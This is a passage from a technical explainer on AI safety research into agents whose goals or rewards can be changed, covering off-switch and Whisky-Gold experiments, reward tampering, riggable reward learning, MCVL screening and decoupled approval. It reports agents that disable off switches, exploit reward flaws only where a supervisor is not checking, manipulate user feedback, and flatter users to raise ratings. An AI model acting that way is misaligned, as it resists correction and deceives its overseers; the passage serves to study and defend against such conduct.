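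Langlois and Everitt compare Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa, while Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually executed. Evolution strategies try variants of a complete policy and favor those that collect the most reward. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values for a world without modifications if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. When Empirical Sarsa converges, it takes future modifications into account but ignores the one that may affect its present action, whereas evolution strategies respond to both.

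Whether an algorithm ignores the modifications depends on whether its learning target uses the executed next action. Researchers had previously suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm was "on-policy", meaning it learns about the policy it is following, or "off-policy", meaning it learns about another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores the modifications.

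In the first experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and the environment reverses the choice 10% of the time. In simulation, completing the task pays 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward function pays 1. In reality these pay 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3 points. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column follows from the payoffs:

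| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would have an expected reward of 1.8. The policy learned by evolution strategies gets more reward by behaving well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because these algorithms make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

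The other two experiments use small gridworlds. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can collect a small reward by drinking whisky, but many of its moves are random afterward. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. These results show the trade-off from the $\lambda$ calculation, in that an agent that ignores changes to its later behavior is easy to stop but doesn't avoid damage.

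Langlois and Everitt suggest a partial solution. If the designer records the move that the agent selected while drunk instead of the random move it made, the drunkenness counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The designer can leave the off switch as a modification of actions, so the agent still ignores it. This works only if the modification depends on nothing but the state and the agent's policy in that state, which isn't true of the supervisor who simulates the agent elsewhere.

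### From interruptions to changed goals

Everitt and Hutter read these results as a hint that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering, and that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. A changed goal resembles an interruption because both lead the agent to later take actions that its present plan wouldn't choose. Unlike an interruption, though, a changed goal also changes the rewards in the training data.

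An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning on episodes with corrections therefore learns to seek or avoid the user, like a planner whose reward predictor was trained on observed rewards. To get a TI-ignoring agent, the designer must also score every recorded board with the current reward function before training on it. After this relabeling, the best achievable score from a given board is the same whether or not the user has changed the parameter, so the agent has no incentive to seek or avoid the change.

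Common shortcuts can undo the agent's indifference to changes in its future goals. Many deep-learning versions of Q-learning add up the rewards of several recorded steps before they apply the maximum, which speeds up learning. If the user corrected the agent just before those steps, the recorded actions already serve the new goal. The old reward function scores these actions poorly, which lowers the estimated value of meeting the user. With five recorded steps, the learning target uses the agent's actual behavior for up to four later actions and falsely assumes that all actions after them serve the old goal.

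Training a policy on complete episodes accounts for the full effect of changes to its goals. Suppose engineers score each episode by the original reward function, and users sometimes correct the agent halfway through. Episodes with a correction score lower, so training favors policies that prevent corrections. This corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, although such a policy may contain no explicit planner or forecast. The result for evolution strategies shows the same problem for interruptions, which answers part of the question that Orseau and Armstrong left open.

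### Must a capable agent learn the missing path anyway?

One objection is that this care over training is futile, because a capable agent needs an accurate model of cause and effect, and an accurate model would include the path from a changed reward function to changed behavior. Recent theorems seem to support this objection.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that make one decision and must cope with changes in their environment. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as shifting an object in an image. If we know the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all causal influence diagrams that meet two conditions, we can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility. If the agent falls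 short of the optimum by a small amount $\delta$, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may go undetected.

The first condition is that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The second is that the decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment. The second condition excludes the gridworld and MDPs generally, but Richens and Everitt expect that it can be dropped because it mainly simplifies the proofs.

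The restriction to variables that influence the utility matters more for a TI-ignoring agent. The proof gradually changes the mixture of interventions and records where the optimal decision switches. In the diagram of what a TI-ignoring planner optimizes, the future reward parameter has no path to the score, so intervening on it never switches the decision and the method can't recover anything about it.

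Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act over many steps. Their environment is finite and fully observed, its rules don't change, every state is reachable from every other, and at least two actions are available. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ subgoals, with $n$ greater than 1, and for each goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From its policy alone we can then calculate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

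$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, for example that a certain move succeeds at most 20 times in 50 attempts or that it succeeds more often. The agent's choice shows which goal it can achieve more reliably. By varying the threshold of 20, we can find where the choice switches and use that to estimate the probability that the move succeeds. For $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11.

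This theorem can cover the reward parameter. If the parameter is part of the state and the agent is good at goals such as "flip the diamond parameter, then push a rock", the agent's policy must encode the fact that the tile flips the parameter. But a TI-ignoring agent can have this information and remain indifferent to changes in its future goals, because its false forecast is about which actions it will choose later, and the theorem only covers what follows each action. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

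Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends such results to agents that choose partly at random, do well only on average, or see only part of the state. The central step treats each prediction as a bet between two options with success probabilities $u_L$ and $u_R$. If the agent puts probability $w$ on the worse option, its relative loss is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{|u_L-u_R|}{\max\{u_L,u_R\}}.$$

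If two options have success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, an agent with a loss of at most 0.05 picks the worse one at most 7.5% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the agent can pick the worse option every time and stay within the same limit. If they are equal, it loses nothing whichever option it picks. Under the TI-ignoring objective, a future change of goal doesn't affect the score, so this objective alone gives the agent no incentive to predict the effects of the change. Nayebi accordingly states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

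The objection depends on what training selects for. If engineers select agents by the reward they actually collect, as measured by the original reward function, in episodes with corrections, a TI-ignoring agent does badly, and training will favor one that foresees corrections. If they select by the hypothetical objective, none of the three theorems shows that the agent must give up its false forecast or that it will keep it. An agent trained for many other purposes may well know what happens to agents whose goals change, and the design must then keep this knowledge from affecting the plan's score.

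### Checks after training

An engineer can first check the training code to see whether the next action in each training target is the best one under the current reward function, one drawn from the agent's present policy, or the recorded one. Recorded actions from after a correction leak information about the changed goal into training. So do actions supplied by a separate network that learned them from such recordings.

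We can test the trained planner by having it score the same board twice, just after an imagined visit to the user, changing only the reward parameter. Suppose the score is 100 with the old parameter and 99.2 with the corrected one. The agent would give up as much as 0.8 points to prevent this correction. To find $\lambda$, we let a copy of the agent play on in a simulator with the corrected goal, and score the result by the old reward function. If the copy earns 50 instead of 100, then $L = 100 - 50 = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.8/50 = 0.016$.

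The same comparison can help tell the two leaks apart. Later actions that serve a different goal can't do better under the current reward function than the best actions for the current goal. So in an otherwise exact planner, a leak in $\lambda$ never raises the score, whatever the new parameter is. If the score rises when the new function gives more reward, the planner is also using the future reward function, which is the leak in $\varepsilon$.

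The agent's choices are more informative than a world model extracted with the method of Richens and colleagues, because a TI-ignoring agent may know what the user's tile does. Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold work best as a pair, since an agent that leaves the switch alone may not have learned how to disable it. If it also drinks the whisky after enough practice to know the consequences, ignorance is a less likely explanation. The tester can then vary how many points the agent loses by going to the switch and find the largest loss it accepts. The correction must matter enough to the agent, because with $L = 1$ and a detour that loses 2 points, even an agent with $\lambda = 1$ would appear indifferent.

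One test at the end of training isn't enough if the agent keeps learning. In theory, Virtual Sarsa ignores the off-switch, but Langlois and Everitt found that its average probability of disabling the switch rose again near the end of their Off-Switch experiment, and individual runs fluctuated between strategies. They attribute the rise to instability from a fixed learning rate.

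## Check how the reward function is learned and updated

In the gridworld, the reward parameter changes when the agent steps on a tile. In many systems it changes because a second learning process keeps updating it. Everitt and Hutter analyze *online reward modeling*, in which a user gives feedback $D_t$ while the agent works, and a reward model turns all the feedback so far into the current parameter:

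$$\Theta_t = RM(D_1,\dots,D_t).$$

The user can correct the reward function whenever the agent finds a flaw in it. But the agent's actions affect the user's feedback, which creates the path $A_k \to S_{k+1} \to D_{k+1} \to \Theta_{k+1}$. Scoring plans with the current reward function does not remove this path, so feedback that the agent corrupts by accident still affects the goal of its next plan.

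### An expert and a fool

Everitt and Hutter add an expert and a fool to the gridworld. The user's diamond and rock parameters are randomly set to +1 or −1 at the start, and the agent doesn't know the values. The expert tells the agent the correct values. The fool always reports +1 for both. The reward model treats the report as correct whichever of them the agent visits.

In a simpler version, the user wants diamonds, the expert has already said so, and the agent has two moves left. An attempt to gather a diamond succeeds 25% of the time, and an attempt to gather a rock always succeeds. Each success earns 1 point if the object matches the latest feedback. The fool now always answers "rock". A standard agent asks the fool and then gathers a rock, because that earns 1 point, while two attempts at a diamond have an expected reward of 0.5. A TI-ignoring agent scores the rock by the expert's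 answer, which gives 0, so it tries for diamonds.

With a leak of $\varepsilon$, the fool's plan is worth $\varepsilon$ to the TI-ignoring agent, so if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5, the agent asks the fool. With ten moves left, the diamonds are worth 2.5 and the fool's plan is worth $9\varepsilon$, which lowers the threshold to 0.28.

A TI-considering agent tries to keep its current reward function, so it avoids feedback. If the expert and the fool chase it, it runs from both until one catches it, and then it runs only from the other. Everitt and Hutter therefore prefer the TI-ignoring agent for reward modeling.

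But the TI-ignoring agent doesn't seek out the expert either, and may wander until it meets the expert or the fool by chance. Everitt and Hutter expect it to meet the expert first in most episodes because of the board's layout, and they warn that designers of real systems must make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback. Suppose the agent meets the fool first in 20% of episodes. The fool's answer is right only if the user likes both objects, which is one case in four. The agent then starts with the wrong goal in 15% of all episodes, even though its planner has no leak.

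The agent may also carry out a plan that happens to stop the user from giving any more feedback. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter advise prioritizing the reward model's training over the policy's, so that the reward model always scores such plans low.

### Learning the intended reward directly

One alternative is to make the agent's reward depend on the user's true preferences $\Theta_*$, which the agent never observes and has to infer from feedback. The agent starts with a prior belief about these preferences and updates it by Bayes' rule, using a *likelihood*. This is the probability of each piece of feedback given the user's preferences and the situation. Because feedback is only evidence about $\Theta_*$, changing it doesn't change $\Theta_*$ itself, so the agent has a reason to make feedback more informative but not to push it in a particular direction.

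A Bayesian agent can't plan to shift its own expected belief. For any policy $\pi$ and any possible preferences $\theta$,

$$\sum_D P(D \mid \pi)\,P(\theta \mid D,\pi) = \sum_D P(D,\theta \mid \pi) = P(\theta).$$

The left side is the belief the agent expects to hold after seeing the feedback. It equals the agent's present belief because the agent uses the same model to predict the feedback and to interpret it, and because the agent's policy can't affect preferences the user already has.

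Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user wanting rocks and treats an answer as 60% reliable. A "yes" raises the probability to 0.6 and a "no" lowers it to 0.4. The agent considers both answers equally likely, so its expected belief is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$.

Now suppose one network predicts the feedback and a separate component interprets it. The network correctly predicts that the fool always says yes, but the interpreter still treats the answer as 60% reliable. The expected belief after a visit to the fool is $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$, a planned shift of 0.1. If gathering rocks is worth 100 points when the user wants them and nothing otherwise, this shift adds 10 points to the plan's value, and the agent will give up to 10 points to visit the fool. If the interpreter treats repeated answers as independent, six visits raise the belief to 0.92. A consistent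 model would leave the belief at 0.5, because the fool says yes whatever the user wants.

This mismatch can easily arise in a learned system. The agent observes feedback, so it can learn to predict it, but it never observes $\Theta_*$, so it can't learn the likelihood from any amount of data. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the designer has to specify it. One proposal is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally toward the intended goal, but this assumption doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. A wrong likelihood causes problems even when the agent uses the same model to predict and interpret feedback. An agent that finds the expert and the fool equally credible may ask both and average their answers. It can also become confident in the wrong preferences and dismiss the user's real corrections as uninformative. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent ignore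 future changes to the likelihood, so that it won't resist when the designer corrects the likelihood.

Direct learning also needs the three earlier assumptions about missing arrows, applied to the user's feedback and preferences. Even then, the agent might interrogate the user forcefully to learn more. But it also has a reason to keep the feedback channel working. Because it expects to learn more about its goal, it may hesitate to start an unstoppable diamond-making process.

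### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends this analysis to any process that learns a reward function while the agent acts. It calls a process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function. The inconsistent Bayesian agent's learning process is riggable, because its expected belief is 0.6 if it visits the fool and 0.5 if it doesn't. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment alone determine the reward function or its probabilities, so the agent can only learn what those facts are.

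In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1. The same rule can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

| The child's belief | Type of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | uninfluenceable | none, since both would give the same answer |
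| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | unriggable but influenceable | none on average, but it decides the career if the parents disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | riggable | it decides the career |

An agent with a riggable learning process may choose an action that loses reward under every reward function it could learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whatever the career. It would get 9 points instead of 10 as a banker, and 0 instead of 1 as a doctor. It still asks her, because it would then get 9 points as a banker, but only 1 as a doctor if it asked the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that for every riggable process, some relabeling of its reward functions leads the agent to accept one.

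Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A designer who checks only that the expected reward function stays the same would miss this problem.

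Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse nearly holds, because if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one.

### The reward function that would have resulted

The second design that puts the reward function beyond the agent's influence uses a counterfactual, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximize the reward that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on.

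In general, the designer fixes a safe policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ that the agent doesn't optimize. The agent uses its real experience to work out what feedback that policy would have received, then optimizes the resulting reward function. In the gridworld, the safe policy could stay in the left half of the board, where it can reach the expert but not the fool. An agent that has explored the whole board can predict what feedback the expert would have given.

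Armstrong and colleagues tested this construction with Q-learning on a small board with money, a stethoscope and the two parents. Each move costs 0.1 points. The safe policy walks to the mother, so her answer counts as correct, although the father is closer. They ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup. The learned policies have these values:

| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
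|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because only her actual answer changes its reward function. In the second row, it avoids both parents. Until it asks a parent, it counts half of the banker's reward, so it takes the money for $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$ points by its own estimate. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer.

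The counterfactual agent needs an accurate model of how the user would have updated the reward function under a safe policy, though it doesn't need a hand-written likelihood for corrupted feedback. Everitt and Hutter require the user's way of updating the reward function to work the same in the real and the imagined world, and they note that the calculation can take a lot of computation. If the model predicts the user's hypothetical answer partly from what a manipulated user says now, this restores the causal path from manipulation to reward. The agent may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. For example, a user who sees the agent exploit a flaw may add a rule against it, but the imagined user adds no such rule if the safe policy would never have exposed the flaw.

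Requiring the learning process to be unriggable conflicts with the purpose of online feedback. Armstrong and colleagues state that a learning process that people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". They leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

### Screening each new experience

A more modest approach lets the agent influence its training data but screens the data before learning from them. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply it to agents that store each experience as a transition: a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. The agent learns action values $Q_\theta$ from these stored transitions and also trains a reward model $R_\psi$ to predict the observed rewards. Their method, MCVL for short, handles a new transition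 as follows:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, store the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the stored data and the other on the same data plus the new transition, for the same number of steps (5,000 by default in the gridworlds).
3. Let both trained copies act from the same starting states, by default for 20 runs of 30 steps in the gridworlds. Score each run with the agent's present networks:

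$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

4. Store the transition if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.

MCVL applies a TI-considering planner's test to what the agent learns but not to its actions, so the agent can still press a tampering switch while exploring. The method also needs initial data without false rewards. Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in safe versions of their four gridworlds and from random movements of three simulated robots.

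| Environment | Source of false reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | one cell pays 5 points, but using it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is half of the time |
| Tomato Watering | a bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
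| Reacher, a robot arm | holding the arm's tip in a small region for 15 steps pays 50 points |
| Ant, a legged robot | hitting the ground hard at speed pays ten times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | running fast with its front tip low pays a bonus that grows as the tip drops |

They compared MCVL with the same learning algorithm without screening, an "Oracle" trained on the true reward, and a policy that stopped learning after the initial data, with ten runs each. The unscreened algorithms learned to exploit the false rewards. MCVL's final true performance was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven environments. The policy that stopped learning did much worse on the robots, so MCVL did not avoid exploiting the false rewards merely by ceasing to learn. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the 5 points does no harm, MCVL admitted every transition.

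Screening increased training time by a factor of 1.8 for Reacher, 3.0 for Ant and 4.2 for HalfCheetah. Without initial training, MCVL did no better in Box Moving than the unscreened algorithm, but 300 steps of initial training were enough for all ten runs to succeed.

To see how much of this success comes from the screening, Opryshko and colleagues removed it and trained the agent on the predictions of a reward model frozen after the initial training. This simpler agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven environments, so a reward function learned before any tampering was sufficient protection there. In Absent Supervisor, however, nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst Oracle run, while MCVL stayed at the Oracle's level. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and the predicted reward rose far above any achievable reward. The simpler agent also failed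 in Tomato Watering, but MCVL succeeded there only with a simulator that the bucket couldn't fool, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screening.

Another common defense penalizes the agent for behaving differently from a known safe policy. Opryshko and colleagues looked for a penalty weight at which the Oracle's policy would score higher than both the safe policy and the one that exploits the false reward. In Rocks and Diamonds, no such weight existed for any run in any of the four versions they tried. In Absent Supervisor, one existed for 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the version.

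The long forecast was necessary. Comparing the policies before and after a single training step was unreliable, because the policy changes only after the networks have begun to value the false reward. Replacing rejected rewards with punishments worked less well than discarding the transitions. The punishments accumulated in the stored data and kept the forecast copies from learning the behavior that the check was supposed to detect.

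MCVL became less reliable when the environment differed more from the initial data. Showing ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change, made the reward predictions inaccurate and led to missed transitions, as did removing two walls. During development, Opryshko and colleagues also found that a comparison could miss harm that was already irreversible. Once a rock was stuck in the goal area, both copies got the same result, so the researchers changed the method to start every comparison from the beginning of an episode. The main experiments used the environment's true rules for these simulated runs, and only Box Moving also tested a learned world model.

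### When the present estimate is wrong

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same margin as the earlier condition for planners with inexact models. If the score of each copy is within $B$ of its true value, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower true performance by more than $2B$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2B$. With exact simulation, a reward model that is off by at most $e_R$ and action values that are off by at most $e_Q$,

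$$B \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,e_R + \gamma^n e_Q.$$

For the gridworld settings Opryshko and colleagues usually use, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, the bound is about $15.7\,e_R + 0.21\,e_Q$. With a reward error of 0.05 and perfect action values, the bound is 0.79, so the guarantee doesn't cover losses below about twice that, or 1.6 points out of a maximum total of 20. They expect the actual margin to be smaller because the two copies share many errors that cancel. That is plausible for general errors, but not for an estimator that specifically overrates tampering.

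The guarantee also covers only one transition at a time. The agent retrains its reward model and action values on every transition it admits, so a series of small mistakes can gradually change how it judges later transitions. The agent also never runs the comparison on false rewards that differ from the prediction by less than the first step's threshold.

Screening can't help if the estimator already values the wrong behavior. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to keep collecting boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model has learned that boosts are valuable, MCVL admits transitions that lead to more of them.

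MCVL can also reject the user's corrections. Suppose the user corrects the gridworld's starting parameters, so the next rock brings −1 instead of the predicted +1. A copy trained on this transition learns to avoid rocks, so the current estimator gives it a lower score and MCVL discards the transition. None of the seven environments includes such a correction. A designer could let the user's feedback bypass the screening, but would then have to show that the agent's actions can't influence that feedback.

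## Set up decoupled approval so that queries and actions are independent

Decoupled approval lets the agent's actions influence its feedback, as long as that influence doesn't favor the action being judged. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates two choices that ordinary reinforcement learning combines. At each step, the agent executes one action and asks its supervisor about another, drawn independently. Training then uses the answer to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about. The agent doesn't need a world model, query access to a reward program, or a boundary between the reward parameter and the rest of the state.

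### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

The setting comes from Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, who call it a corrupt-feedback MDP. It has the usual states, actions and transitions, and a true reward $r(s,a)$ that the agent never sees. The true reward only serves to evaluate the agent. Training uses a separate feedback signal, which arrives in three stages:

1. In state $S_t$, the agent executes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$.
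2. The supervisor answers the query with the true feedback $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$.
3. The environment moves to $S_{t+1}$, and the agent observes $\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$.

The function $c$ describes how the new state distorts the feedback, and the *corruption* is the difference between $\tilde D_{t+1}$ and $D_{t+1}$. The executed action can affect the corruption only through the new state.

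In decoupled approval, each query is an action, and the supervisor's answer is *approval*, a number that is higher for actions the supervisor prefers. Unlike a reward, which covers a single step, approval is meant to account for an action's long-term consequences. The agent can therefore learn which action has the highest approval in each state without planning ahead. Uesato and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough that choosing these actions maximizes the true reward in the long run.

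They also assume that corruption adds the same amount whatever the query:

$$c(s,k,d) = d + c_s.$$

The offset $c_s$ can be different in every state and as large as we like. For example, if a digital assistant's flattery puts the user in a good mood, the corruption fits this formula when that mood adds 10 points to the user's next rating whatever it is about, but not when the user adds 10 points only when rating flattery. Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, particularly because some actions may raise the feedback for queries about those same actions.

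### Why learning needs an assumption about corruption

If the corruption is unrestricted, no agent can learn the task reliably, even with decoupling. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by pairing each environment with a mirror image.

Let the true reward lie between 0 and 1 at every step. In the mirror environment, a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$, and a different corruption function offsets the change, so the agent observes the same rewards. It therefore behaves the same way in both environments. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first, it collects $t - G$ in the second.

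Suppose there are 100 steps, and the best and worst possible totals in the first environment are 90 and 10. The best total in the mirror environment is then 100 − 10 = 90 as well. If the agent's total in the first environment is $G$, its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best total, is $90 - G$ there and $90 - (100 - G) = G - 10$ in the mirror environment. The two regrets add up to 80 for any agent, so at least one of them is 40 or more, which is half of the worst possible policy's regret of 80. In general, any policy's regret in its least favorable environment is at least half of the largest regret any policy can have.

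Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot's observations would be the same whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes were false, so it can't learn from them that it should bake cakes instead.

In decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent can observe the reward of states other than the one it is in. It still can't distinguish a world without corruption from one where every state corrupts the feedback consistently. It can learn the true reward if the designer limits the number of corrupting states to $q$ and the agent observes each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With more than $2q$ observations, the correct reports outnumber the false ones, so three are enough when there is one corrupting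 state.

Uesato and colleagues restrict the form of the corruption instead of the number of corrupting states. Even if every state adds an offset, the feedback still shows which of two queried actions the supervisor prefers, as long as both receive the same offset on average.

### The policy-gradient algorithm

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ so that well-rated actions become more likely. One step of the decoupled version, DA-PG, works as follows:

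1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$, and independently draw a query $k$ from the same distribution.
3. Execute $a$, which leads to the next state $s'$.
4. Receive the observed approval for the query, $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
5. Update the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

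Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The gradient in the last line, called the *score*, gives the direction to move the parameters to make $k$ more likely. Setting $k = a$ in the second line turns the algorithm back into an ordinary policy gradient trained on approval.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the corruption has no effect on the average update. Substituting the additive form of the corruption gives

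$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr].$$

The last term is a product of two separate averages because the offset depends on the executed action, the score depends on the query, and the agent draws the two independently. The average score is zero:

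$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so making one query more likely makes others less likely. The corruption term therefore disappears, leaving the update that an ordinary policy gradient would make with uncorrupted approval. In the ordinary algorithm, the same draw determines both the offset and the score, so the expectation doesn't split into two factors.

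The digital assistant example illustrates how the terms cancel. The assistant flatters the user with probability 0.2 and otherwise books a flight. The user's true approval is 0 for flattery and 1 for the booking, and flattering the user adds 10 to the next rating. If a single parameter controls the probability of flattery through the standard logistic function, the score is 0.8 for a query about flattery and −0.2 for a query about the booking.

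| Executed | Queried | Probability | Observed approval | Score | Contribution to the average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flattery | flattery | 0.04 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.320 |
| flattery | booking | 0.16 | 11 | −0.2 | −0.352 |
| booking | flattery | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| booking | booking | 0.64 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.128 |

The contributions add up to −0.16, so the assistant learns to flatter less. The average update would be the same without any corruption, because the extra 10 points add 0.32 in the first row and subtract 0.32 in the second. With an ordinary policy gradient, the query is always about the executed action, so the average update is $0.2 \times 10 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 1 \times 0.2 = 1.44$, and the assistant learns to flatter more.

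The corruption cancels only on average. When the assistant flatters the user and happens to ask about flattery, that single update pushes it toward flattery by $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ times the learning rate, which is 50 times the average update. A larger corruption doesn't bias the training, but it makes the updates noisier, so the agent needs more updates or a smaller learning rate.

Uesato and colleagues also prove that the average update never lowers expected approval when the policy is an adjustable mix of two fixed policies. They can't prove that training a neural network reaches the best policy, but ordinary policy gradients don't guarantee this either.

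Decoupled approval doesn't require the supervisor to recognize tampering. The agent could get a similar result by proposing each action in words and waiting for a score before acting, because an action can't corrupt a score that the supervisor has already given. With decoupled approval, the agent can keep acting while the supervisor evaluates queries later.

### The Q-learning variant

Uesato and colleagues apply the same idea to Q-learning. In their algorithm, DA-QL, the table entry $Q(s,k)$ estimates the approval of action $k$ in state $s$. The agent mostly executes the action with the highest value and, in a separate draw, mostly asks about the one with the highest value. It then updates the entry for the queried action:

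$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde d, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)}.$$

$M(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$, and $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ is the probability of asking about $k$. The update omits the next state's value because approval already covers later consequences. Dividing by the query's probability makes the updates for rare queries larger. A query the agent makes 10% of the time moves its entry five times as far as one it makes 50% of the time, so all the entries change at the same average rate. Without this correction, the algorithm can still learn to tamper.

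The agent explores less over time when choosing actions, but it keeps a minimum probability of asking about every action. It can therefore continue learning about actions it has almost stopped taking.

For additive, query-independent corruption in a finite environment, Uesato and colleagues prove that with probability 1

$$\bigl[Q(s,k) - Q(s,k')\bigr] - \bigl[\delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k')\bigr] \to 0$$

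for any two actions $k$ and $k'$. The values themselves may be wrong. If the true approvals are 1 and 0, the table might contain 3 and 2. But the differences are right, so the table ranks the actions as the supervisor does, and an agent that picks the highest value ends up with the action the supervisor likes best.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Reinforcement learning simulators normally pass the reward to the agent through a channel outside the simulated world, where the agent's actions can't affect it. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a 3D environment without such a channel. The agent has to read its feedback from *registers*, physical objects in the same rooms as the agent.

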